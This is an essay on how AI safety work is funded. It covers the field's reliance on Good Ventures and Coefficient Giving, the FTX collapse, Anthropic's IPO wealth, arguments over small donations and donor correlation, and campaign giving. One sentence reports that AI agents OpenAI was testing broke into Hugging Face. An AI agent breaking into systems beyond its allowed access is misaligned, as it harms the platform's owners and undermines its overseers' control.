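# Small donors and AI safety's dependence on billionaires

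## Who pays for AI safety, and how the FTX collapse changed it

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Nonprofits do much of this work, funded mostly by a few very rich people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are by far the largest donors. Some writers argue that the field should also recruit many ordinary donors, so that its survival does not depend on one or two fortunes. Others reply that small donations hardly matter compared with a billionaire's, or that they take too much effort to raise.

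The argument depends on donor size. Small donors give up to about $1,000 a year, and mid-sized donors give roughly $1,000 to $25,000. A mega-donor is a person or foundation able to give tens of millions of dollars a year or more.

Some AI safety nonprofits study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or how to catch them when they do not. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, advise governments, or train newcomers to the field. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. Redwood had received a philanthropic grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, who heads the organisation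 that made the grant, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

Much of the money reached the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them give to global health charities, and many came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks facing humanity. Moskovitz and Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into a separate grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures supplies most of the money but has no staff (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and Coefficient's staff find and recommend the grants.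 Coefficient also funds much of the EA movement's infrastructure, so the same fortune supports both the AI safety organisations and the community many of their staff come from.

### The funders in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

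No other funder gives nearly as much, though several are growing quickly too. The figures below are rough, and some of those for 2026 are little more than extrapolations.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
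| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None (began in 2026) | $20 million |
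| Manifund | Large and small donors, through an open platform | $6 million | $6 million |

Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for several causes will go to safety. Some dollars are also counted twice, because one funder on the list gives through another. Coefficient's 2025 total also depends on what one includes, and a count from its public grants database comes to about $400 million.

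With those cautions, Coefficient accounted for about 70% of the 2025 money in the table and would account for a little under 60% in 2026. Its share is falling because other mega-donors are arriving, and the table shows no sign of a surge in small gifts.

Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, supplied about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, of which over $200 million came from other donors, more than double the previous year's amount. Coefficient has not published the split for its AI grants, but if it was the same, Good Ventures supplied somewhat over half of the AI safety money in the table for 2025.

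Direct gifts from individuals are much harder to count because nonprofits tend to publish only their large gifts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, leaves gifts below $70,000 off its donor list, *Funders*. It acknowledges smaller gifts from individuals but gives no total. The list includes a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, and matching it would take more than 22,000 people giving $1,000 each. Funds that take money from the public are small by comparison. Manifund distributes about $6 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an older EA fund that makes grants to individuals and new projects, distributes about $3 million. Not all of this money comes from small donors.

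### Plenty, then collapse

Five years earlier, many people in EA thought the movement had more money than it could use. Those who put it carefully said that funds were growing faster than the number of committed people able to spend them well, and called this a "funding overhang". In conversation, people often simplified this to "EA is overfunded", although some causes and many young organisations were still short of cash.

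In its early years, EA recommended earning to give, which means choosing or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. The practice later lost favour, and by 2021 some people who had taken this path felt unwelcome. Several who attended the movement's London conference that year said they felt completely undervalued there, and the organisers had at first turned down one such donor who sat on the boards of more than one EA organisation.

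Money seemed even more plentiful in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, the first funder comparable to Open Philanthropy. The wealth of the founders of FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda, made up an estimated 35% of all the money available to EA. People expected FTX to supply 28% to 40% of the movement's 2022 grants for longtermist work, meaning work on the long-run future of humanity, including AI safety.

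FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had planned their work, or left jobs, around grants that would never arrive. Others had received their money but might have to give it back, because those who wind up a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed (a "clawback"). Grantees might have had better protection if FTX had made all its grants through a registered charity.

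The deeper problem was that about 85% of the funding that EA expected had come from two pools of money, which together depended on the value of two or three volatile assets. This was widely known, but forecasts of future funding seldom allowed for a year in which one pool lost most of its value. Some grantees may have relied on those forecasts when they took on buildings or other fixed costs.

The mega-donors could have diversified their own wealth, but a founder who sells a large part of a company may crash its price, and a movement that requires such a sale before accepting gifts will probably receive fewer of them. Holding a volatile stock can also be very profitable. Finding more donors is usually easier than changing existing donors' portfolios. It also means more people make funding decisions, so one rejection is less likely to end a project.

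Few people thought that small gifts could replace the lost billions. Even movements that court small donors tend to get most of their money from a few large donors. The argument for recruiting widely was that it would make total funding steadier and occasionally bring in someone very rich, as pledge drives among ordinary donors already had. Small gifts to popular charities might also free a larger donor's money for riskier or stranger projects. This is a form of funging, the field's term for one donor's gift leading another to give less to the same recipient and spend the difference elsewhere. People disagree about whether funging makes small gifts more or less worthwhile.

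After the collapse, the same number of applicants were competing for much less money, and the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant, went up. A project that would have cleared it comfortably in mid-2022 could be rejected a year later without having become any worse. The release of ChatGPT, also in November 2022, brought a rush of new people into AI safety, and funding did not keep pace.

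New grantmakers appeared in 2023. Austin Chen, formerly of the forecasting company Manifold Markets, founded Manifund, where individual "regrantors" can publicly approve a grant within days. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started AISTOF, which pools several donors' money for urgent gaps and has since raised about $30 million. Earning to give recovered some of its standing, and the group High Impact Professionals offered a community to people who did it. But these efforts together were small compared with what FTX had promised, and the field went back to relying on Open Philanthropy.

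### Good Ventures narrows its giving

The second shock was much smaller in dollars. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. *An update from Good Ventures* brought the news to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but did not list the areas. Readers pieced together a list in the comments: wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), gene editing, and some AI work.

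Moskovitz joined the discussion and gave mostly non-financial reasons. He wrote that each unusual area used up his time, energy and reputation because he had to be ready to defend it. He had less conviction about insects than about chickens or pigs, for example, and in such cases he would rather see someone who felt strongly "take the wheel". He also worried that grants on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about conscious, Terminator-like machines.

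Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed sharply. He thought a community that does not ask whether the minds it hopes to control have moral value had lost its way. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of the previous year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. That is a fair objection to the reputational argument, but it doesn't address the point about Moskovitz's limited time.

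The exchange also included a dispute about how the field had come to depend on one funder. Habryka had built SFF's grant process and later Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors other than Tallinn distribute money. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund Lightspeed's development and had cut its support for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. One reader replied that Tallinn was the natural funder for tools that served Tallinn's own giving, and that money from Open Philanthropy would have done little to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz mostly agreed with Habryka and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". Moskovitz wrote that plurality had felt on its way when FTX appeared, but no longer did.

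An organisation in one of the affected areas could lose most of its potential income, even though five per cent sounds small. By late 2024, groups that Good Ventures would not fund had access to perhaps a quarter of the philanthropic money in AI safety. In that year's SFF round, they faced a funding bar an estimated 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. SFF gave over $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but Lightcone still had a large shortfall. So did other organisations that Good Ventures had not dropped but was not funding, including think tanks outside the United States that did not want to look beholden to an American foundation.

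Some political work also lacked funding. According to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. One participant replied that a donor is entitled to set such limits, but that one this dominant should be open about them, because someone who cares about an excluded niche might do more good by earning to give than by working in it.

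US law also limits what donations can fund. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit are tax-deductible, but the nonprofit can do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. Foundations cannot pay for election campaigns, which leaves those to individuals. Some organisations have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, which was getting no money from Open Philanthropy, received $1.1 million from SFF in the 2024 round, and its political affiliate, the Action Fund, received $1.6 million.

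Good Ventures later reversed part of this withdrawal, though grantees had no more say in the reversal than in the original decision. In an October 2025 forum update, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, case by case.

### The money from Anthropic

The next large source of funds is the wealth of AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them also from EA. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Three separate streams of donations could follow, and Canelakes (2026) sets out the terms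 of each in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

The founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Only a month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its lower estimate on the last private share price. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the promises as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. They must hold most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

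The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns, holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The board may add more if the share price rises far enough. Anthropic has given no timetable for payouts. The money is not mainly for AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use and plans to keep its safety research inside the company. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

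The employees' shares matter most to whether the donor base broadens, because thousands of people will decide separately where to give them. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their holdings until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Even then, charities may not receive the money soon, because many employees will use donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

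The sums also change with the market. The fund, the employees' shares and the match, not counting the founders' pledges, were worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading and about $144 billion two trading days later. That $12 billion drop is larger than the $8 billion or so that Coefficient has directed since 2014. Forecasts of yearly giving are even less certain. The figure of roughly $40 billion a year that Berger discussed with Smith comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She assumed that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together hold $370 billion for charity and spend a tenth of it every year. Berger himself said "we have basically no idea" what Anthropic's donors will do. AI safety will also have to compete for the money with global health, animal welfare and many other causes.

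Some nonprofits are preparing anyway. Coefficient Giving cites the expected wave of funding as one reason to spend faster now, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit in an area that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Shorb expects mid-sized donors to be disproportionately important.

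Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, but the public record doesn't show how far Good Ventures already depends on Anthropic's share price. The New York Times reported that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it (quoted at length in Matrice Jacobine, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its US tax return, put its assets at $5.86 billion in June 2023, before the transfer. If the shares went to Good Ventures or to a body that funds the same causes, then the field's oldest mega-donor and its newest donors have much of their money in the same stock. They would be correlated donors, meaning donors likely to stop giving at the same time because they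 share an employer, an asset or an adviser.

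## Whether a small gift adds anything when a billionaire is already paying

A $1,000 gift to AI safety adds to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Coefficient Giving now commits each year. Most of the arguments about whether such gifts matter, on both sides, come from a debate within EA in late 2021, at the time of the funding overhang.

The sceptics agreed that the world neglects AI safety, but they thought EA's donors did not, and that a donor should ask how much the next dollar would achieve. They saw little reason for an amateur to trust a project that Open Philanthropy's professional staff had turned down, or to add money to one it was already funding. Someone who had spotted a project that the staff had missed could describe it on the EA Forum and let a large donor fund it. A small gift in the meantime might only let the work start a little earlier.

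A refusal is weaker evidence than this suggests, because Open Philanthropy's funding bar was high partly because its staff expected to find better grants later. For example, it did not fund a $3.5 billion programme run by CEPI, an international body that develops vaccines against future epidemics. Defenders of small gifts thought that CEPI was still well worth supporting, and that Open Philanthropy was holding out for grants 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. One critic found such patience hard to justify for AI safety, because donors may have only a few decades, or less, to affect how advanced AI turns out. If the critic is right, the bar was too high, and small donors could do a lot of good by funding projects just below it.

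### Where the mega-donor's money goes instead

Why anyone should add to an existing grant is a harder question. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had granted $11 million. CHAI may end up with $1,000 more to spend, in which case the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of the big grant. Or Open Philanthropy may offset the gift by giving CHAI $1,000 less next time. Either way, the defenders argued, a small donor's dollar does roughly as much good as the mega-donor's last dollar.

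They used a model with invented numbers to show how much that might be. The first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. Donors with $10 billion put $1 billion to work at the highest rate and $9 billion at the next, so their average is:

(1 × 1,000 + 9 × 100) ÷ 10 = 190 units per dollar.

If small donors now bring another $1 million, there is still room at the 100-unit rate, so each of their dollars does 100 units of good. That is about half the average, but it equals what the mega-donors' own last dollar achieves. If a second $10 billion arrives instead, only $1 billion of it fits at the 100-unit rate:

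(1 × 100 + 9 × 10) ÷ 10 = 19 units per dollar.

The model is less encouraging once that second fortune is in place, because the next $1 million then does only 10 units of good per dollar. The model's steps exaggerate this drop. The defenders thought returns were roughly logarithmic, which would mean that doubling total funding halves the value of the next dollar. They accepted that money does less good when a field is short of people to hire, but thought the movement could spend billions more to reasonable effect even without new staff.

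The sceptics' main objection was that a mega-donor might not spend the money a small gift frees. They considered three ways a funder might behave.

A funder with a fixed yearly budget spends whatever it saves at CHAI on the next project on its list, so a small donor to CHAI has in effect paid for that project. The sceptics doubted that Open Philanthropy worked this way, because EA's donors had about $46 billion and were giving away only about 1% of it a year.

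Suppose instead that the funder pays for every project above a fixed bar and none below it. If a small donor gives to a project above the bar, the dollar the funder saves stays in the bank. The defenders replied that the bar moves. People who intend to give away nearly their whole fortune set the bar by what they expect their last dollar to achieve, and extra money lowers it slightly. Say a mega-donor plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors give $1 billion between them in the first year. The mega-donor can cut that year's giving to $100 million and give $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. Recipients as a group then get $1.1 billion every year, so total giving over the decade rises by the full $1 billion that the small donors gave.

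Staff time may also limit how much a large funder gives. A funder that has already assessed CHAI can top up its grant with little work, so if a small donor covers that amount instead, the money the funder saves goes unspent until its staff find something new. A gift to a good project the staff haven't had time to assess adds its full value, because no other money was coming.

Funging therefore frees useful money straight away only if the mega-donor's budget is fixed. Otherwise the benefit comes later, if the mega-donor ever spends the money, and a delay of several years is a serious drawback in AI safety. Coefficient's AI commitments are set to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, so its budget does not look fixed. A small gift to an organisation that Coefficient already funds generously is probably worth less than the defenders' argument implies.

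Small donors cannot always find out by asking whether their gifts would add anything. If a small donor learns that a foundation will fill a charity's whole funding gap, they have a reason to give nothing, so the foundation has a reason to keep its plans private.

*The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (Townsend, 2022) argues that small donors shouldn't measure their gifts against what billionaires give. Most people who don't donate $1,000 spend it on themselves, and malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. Donors who care most about the long-run future can always fund those charities, so they should switch to something like AI safety only if they expect it to do more good. Townsend, who worked for Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate, accepted that many people could do more good through their careers. The argument is a good reason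 to give something, but it cannot show that a particular AI safety gift does more good than a gift to a malaria charity.

### Matching and pooling

Open Philanthropy used to avoid providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation would not depend on it too much. If a grantee had reached that limit and could use more money, each dollar from another donor allowed Open Philanthropy to add one of its own. Sceptics argued that a charity that can use only a certain amount will get it from somebody, so a small donor may simply save another donor the money.

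By late 2025, some of the pressure for a limit came from grantees. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A dollar from another funder could then allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more, and Coefficient had occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches too. But small donors can't do much for the largest grantees. To keep Coefficient's share of its funding to half, Resolution would have to raise another $160 million to match Coefficient's grant, or $1,000 each from 160,000 people.

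Smaller US nonprofits may need many donors to qualify as public charities, a status that brings tax and other advantages. To qualify, a nonprofit normally has to get a third of its support from the general public, government or other public charities. One person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. A nonprofit with $3 million in support therefore needs $1 million that counts, and one individual can provide at most $60,000 of it. Some nonprofits can qualify with a tenth if they meet further conditions.

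Small donors can also pool their money in a donor lottery. For example, a hundred people put in $1,000 each, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. On average each person still directs $1,000, but only the winner has to do any research, and $100,000 may be enough to justify taking time off work to do it well. The winner can also delegate the decision or enter a bigger lottery. Supporters thought the best size for a donor was between $100,000 and $100 million, which is enough to pay for careful research but not so much that one controversial grant endangers billions of dollars of other work. A lottery suits people who care only about the expected result, but someone who wants to back a particular project will probably dislike a 99% chance of having no say.

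### Gifts a mega-donor cannot or will not make

Both sides in 2021 ended up giving small donors similar advice, which was to look for things that large foundations are bad at funding.

A foundation spends about as much processing a small grant as a large one, so a request for $500 may not be worth its time. A friend or colleague can decide in an afternoon. A few thousand dollars might pay for someone to retrain, apply to graduate school or test an idea before asking a foundation for more. The donor may also know things about the person that an application wouldn't show. This favours people who already work in AI safety. In 2024 an employee on Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, writing in a personal capacity, urged donors who considered AI the most pressing problem to concentrate their giving on it. The employee argued that spreading money across causes makes sense for a large foundation,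 but that an individual is better off specialising, just as few people would hold several part-time jobs in different fields. Several senior colleagues had argued with the employee about this advice.

New projects can also wait three to six months for a decision from a large funder. An individual who funds those first few months gives the founders time to produce results they can show, and a mega-donor may later give far more. The early gift can be worth many times its size if the project would otherwise have ended, but most donors will struggle to identify such projects, partly because some applicants have already approached every large funder and been given good advice to stop.

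Foundations avoid some projects because they fear embarrassment. A scandal over one grant could damage everything else a multibillion-dollar foundation supports, while a private donor has much less to lose. Good Ventures' withdrawal from digital minds and other unusual areas in 2024 fits this pattern. But in 2021 a manager at EA Funds, which grants out other people's donations, said the organisation was happy to fund strange ideas if they made sense. Strangeness alone is therefore a poor guide to what the larger funders have missed, and some projects are embarrassing because they are likely to do harm.

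Lobbying is a clearer gap, because most philanthropic money in AI safety goes to 501(c)(3) organisations. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, which deters many wealthy donors but usually costs people on ordinary incomes less. Large sums still reach these groups. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours AI regulation, passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without having to name its donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

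### Capped donations and the 2026 elections

Small and mid-sized donors can together give a federal candidate far more than a billionaire can alone, because US election law caps each person's contributions. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Contribution limits*. Five hundred people who each give the full $7,000 can supply $3.5 million, while one billionaire can give only $7,000. A donor lottery doesn't help here, because the winner faces the same cap.

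Half of that money depends on the candidate winning the primary. A campaign that loses has to refund or reassign what people gave for the general election, so the 500 donors would have provided only $1.75 million for the primary. If each person gave $1,000, the most that a small donor gives in a year, raising $3.5 million would take 3,500 people.

The cap does not apply to super PACs, which are political committees that spend independently of candidates and can take unlimited donations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to one that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). To match that, 143 people would have to give the maximum to the same candidate. But direct gifts have an advantage because a campaign can spend them on staff, events and its own message, while a super PAC cannot coordinate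 its advertising with the candidate.

Employees of AI companies gave heavily to campaigns directly in 2026. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic's staff by the end of March, worth over $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI's staff, worth over $300,000. (Coefficient is the main donor to Transformer, an AI news site.) The median Anthropic donor gave campaigns $6,500 in total, so these figures mostly describe mid-sized and larger donors. People who gave less than $200 do not appear in the records.

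The congressional candidates who received the most from Anthropic's staff were Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, with $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's, with more than $110,000. OpenAI's biggest employee donors also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*).

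Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The two largest AI super PAC networks, one on each side of the regulation debate, had spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Anthropic's staff had directly given less than 1% of that amount by March. Wiener won in November, also with help from a super PAC.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million across all races by mid-October. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's EA community, told Curi that the AI industry's super PAC had provoked him into giving. He feared that politicians would otherwise be too afraid of a rich opponent to speak about AI. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million.

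By 6 November, super PACs favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million and those closer to the industry $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry's main network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. The Public First network, which includes Public First Action, did well with Democrats, but most of its Republicans lost.

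Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that year's Democratic wave, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The pro-regulation side also did not win with small gifts, since Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First Action, nearly as much as all the pro-regulation super PACs spent.

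### Is outside money worth two to five times as much?

In October 2025, Coefficient estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside funders are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate is striking because Good Ventures is Coefficient's main backer, but Coefficient was also trying to attract new donors and did not show how it reached the figure.

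Part of the explanation is that Good Ventures turns down some strong projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, and that policy organisations benefit from having donors who suit their politics or country. Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had blind spots. For example, it had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and was glad that an independent fund, AISTOF, had already been paying for some. Its remaining reason was that AI safety as a whole gets too little money, about a twentieth of what philanthropists give to limit climate change. This shortage is a reason to give, but it applies equally to Good Ventures' next dollar, so it cannot explain why an outsider's dollar should do more.

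The estimate was also for people much richer than most EA Forum readers. Coefficient advises donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone with $1,000 might find equally good uses for it, but would have to find them without the staff who picked those opportunities.

The larger budgets of 2026 could push the ratio either way. If Coefficient has lowered its bar to spend three times as much, Good Ventures' marginal grant now does less good, which makes outside opportunities look better by comparison. On the logarithmic curve, tripling the spending would cut the value of the next dollar to a third. The actual drop is probably smaller, because the field now has more researchers and projects. But other mega-donors are funding some of the opportunities that Good Ventures left open, and Good Ventures has reversed part of its 2024 withdrawal. A multiple of two to five therefore looks doubtful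 for any project that only needed a second large funder.

A small gift is more likely to add something where large funders were held back by something other than money, as with a capped campaign donation or a small grant to someone no foundation has met. Anthropic's new wealth will probably narrow the gaps that come from a lack of money, but most employees must hold most of their shares until spring 2027, which is too late for a project that runs out of cash this winter.

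## What many donors change: stability, independence and legitimacy

A gift that adds little to a charity's budget can still make the charity less dependent on its other donors. This is Rowe's main argument for mid-sized donors in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023). In 2016 Abraham Rowe started Utility Farm, a group concerned with wild animal suffering, on about $300 a month from a $35,000 salary. A $500 gift let it buy supplies or hire a contractor, and it eventually had about 50 supporters, none of whom dominated its income. Rowe later worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with about 100 times the revenue but only about as many donors giving over $1,000. It felt more precarious than Utility Farm because losing one donor could do so much damage. Utility Farm had become part of Wild Animal Initiative by the time Good Ventures stopped funding that organisation's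 entire field, a year after Rowe wrote.

### Stability, and donors who leave together

Rowe imagines a new charity that needs $1 million. It could get $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones, or $25 from each of 40,000 people, or $10,000 from each of 100. Rowe thought most EA organisations could only manage the first option, and that they might close if their main donor left. A charity with a handful of staff has little hope of finding 40,000 donors, and a cause that can attract so many probably isn't neglected. A hundred donors are easier to keep, since a few dozen emails a year may be enough. If many of them leave, the charity learns that a lot of people no longer think its work is worth funding.

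How much safety the hundred donors provide depends on whether they really decide separately. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every donor gives the same amount and has a 20% chance of stopping next year. The charity then loses 20% of its income on average, however many donors it has. The number of donors changes how far the loss is likely to stray from that average, which the standard deviation measures. For *n* donors who each stop with probability *p*, where any two donors' decisions have a correlation of *r*, it is:

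standard deviation = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)]

A charity with one donor loses either all of its income or none of it, and the standard deviation of the loss is 40 percentage points. With 100 donors who act independently, the standard deviation is 4 points, so the charity will usually lose between 16% and 24% of its income, and almost never as much as a third.

If the 100 donors' decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 22 points, and the donors protect the charity little more than three independent donors would. Recruiting 10,000 donors of the same kind would still leave the standard deviation at about 22 points, because extra donors average out only the reasons for stopping that they do not share.

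Employees of one AI company are a clear example of correlated donors. If Anthropic's share price halves, all its employees have less to give in the same year, and layoffs would reduce their giving further. Their giving may rise just as suddenly, since most of them will become free to sell their shares at about the same time. A charity that hires staff based on that year's donations could struggle to pay them the next. People who work elsewhere but hold the same shares or follow the same adviser add to the problem. If 50 of the 100 donors worked in an unrelated industry, and the correlation of 0.3 held only within each half, the standard deviation would drop to about 16 points. Who the next donor is can therefore matter more than the number of existing donors. Correlation also weakens Rowe's point about learning from departures, because donors who leave after a market crash are not leaving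 because of the charity's work.

Rowe still wanted large donors. In the discussion under the post, Rowe suggested that an organisation of Rethink's size should get no more than 40% of its money from any one funder. A $10 million organisation might have $4 million from its largest funder, one or two donors giving $500,000 to $1 million, a few giving between $20,000 and $500,000, and many giving less. Mid-sized donors would supply perhaps 15% to 20%, which is $1.5 million to $2 million, or 150 to 200 people giving $10,000 each.

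Gregory Lewis agreed that a charity should prefer more donors if everything else is equal, but thought it seldom is. A mega-donor can make an organisation much larger, and Lewis doubted that Utility Farm's staff would have turned down Rethink's budget to avoid Rethink's fundraising worries. He guessed that donor diversity was worth about 20% of a budget, so an organisation might do better with $800,000 from a reasonably sized group than with $1 million from one donor, but not if the single donor gave $2 million.

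Lewis did not derive the 20%, and the right figure surely varies. A research group with a year's expenses in the bank can survive a lost grant while it looks for another, but one with no reserves may lose staff it spent years training. A mega-donor could provide much of the same security by committing money for several years or giving long notice before leaving, which would take far less effort than finding 100 new donors. But Lewis's main point looks right, because few charities would give up half their budget for a steadier income.

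Research on nonprofit finance also gives diversification only modest support. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that US nonprofits with a more even mix of donations, earned income and investments had less volatile revenue. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019), a meta-analysis, found a small positive association between the two. Other studies favour concentration. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) linked concentrated revenue to faster financial growth. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) examined the 144 US nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from one type of source, such as government or individual donors.

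These studies mostly compare types of income, so they bear only indirectly on Rowe's proposal. A charity funded entirely by gifts from 10,000 people counts as having concentrated income, although no single donor can close it by withdrawing support. Foster and Fine's result is therefore compatible with having many donors. It suggests a small charity should be wary of seeking government contracts, foundation grants and individual gifts at once, since each takes different skills.

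### Independence from one funder's judgement

A dominant funder influences a field even if it never tells grantees what to do. It decides which proposals become projects, and people who need its next grant have reason to propose work it will like and to keep their disagreements quiet. After Good Ventures withdrew from digital minds in 2024, for example, a researcher interested in the subject had a financial reason to choose another one. This influence is hard to measure because nobody records the proposals people decided not to write. Rowe thought organisations with many donors could worry less about what particular powerful people believed and rely more on their own knowledge of the work.

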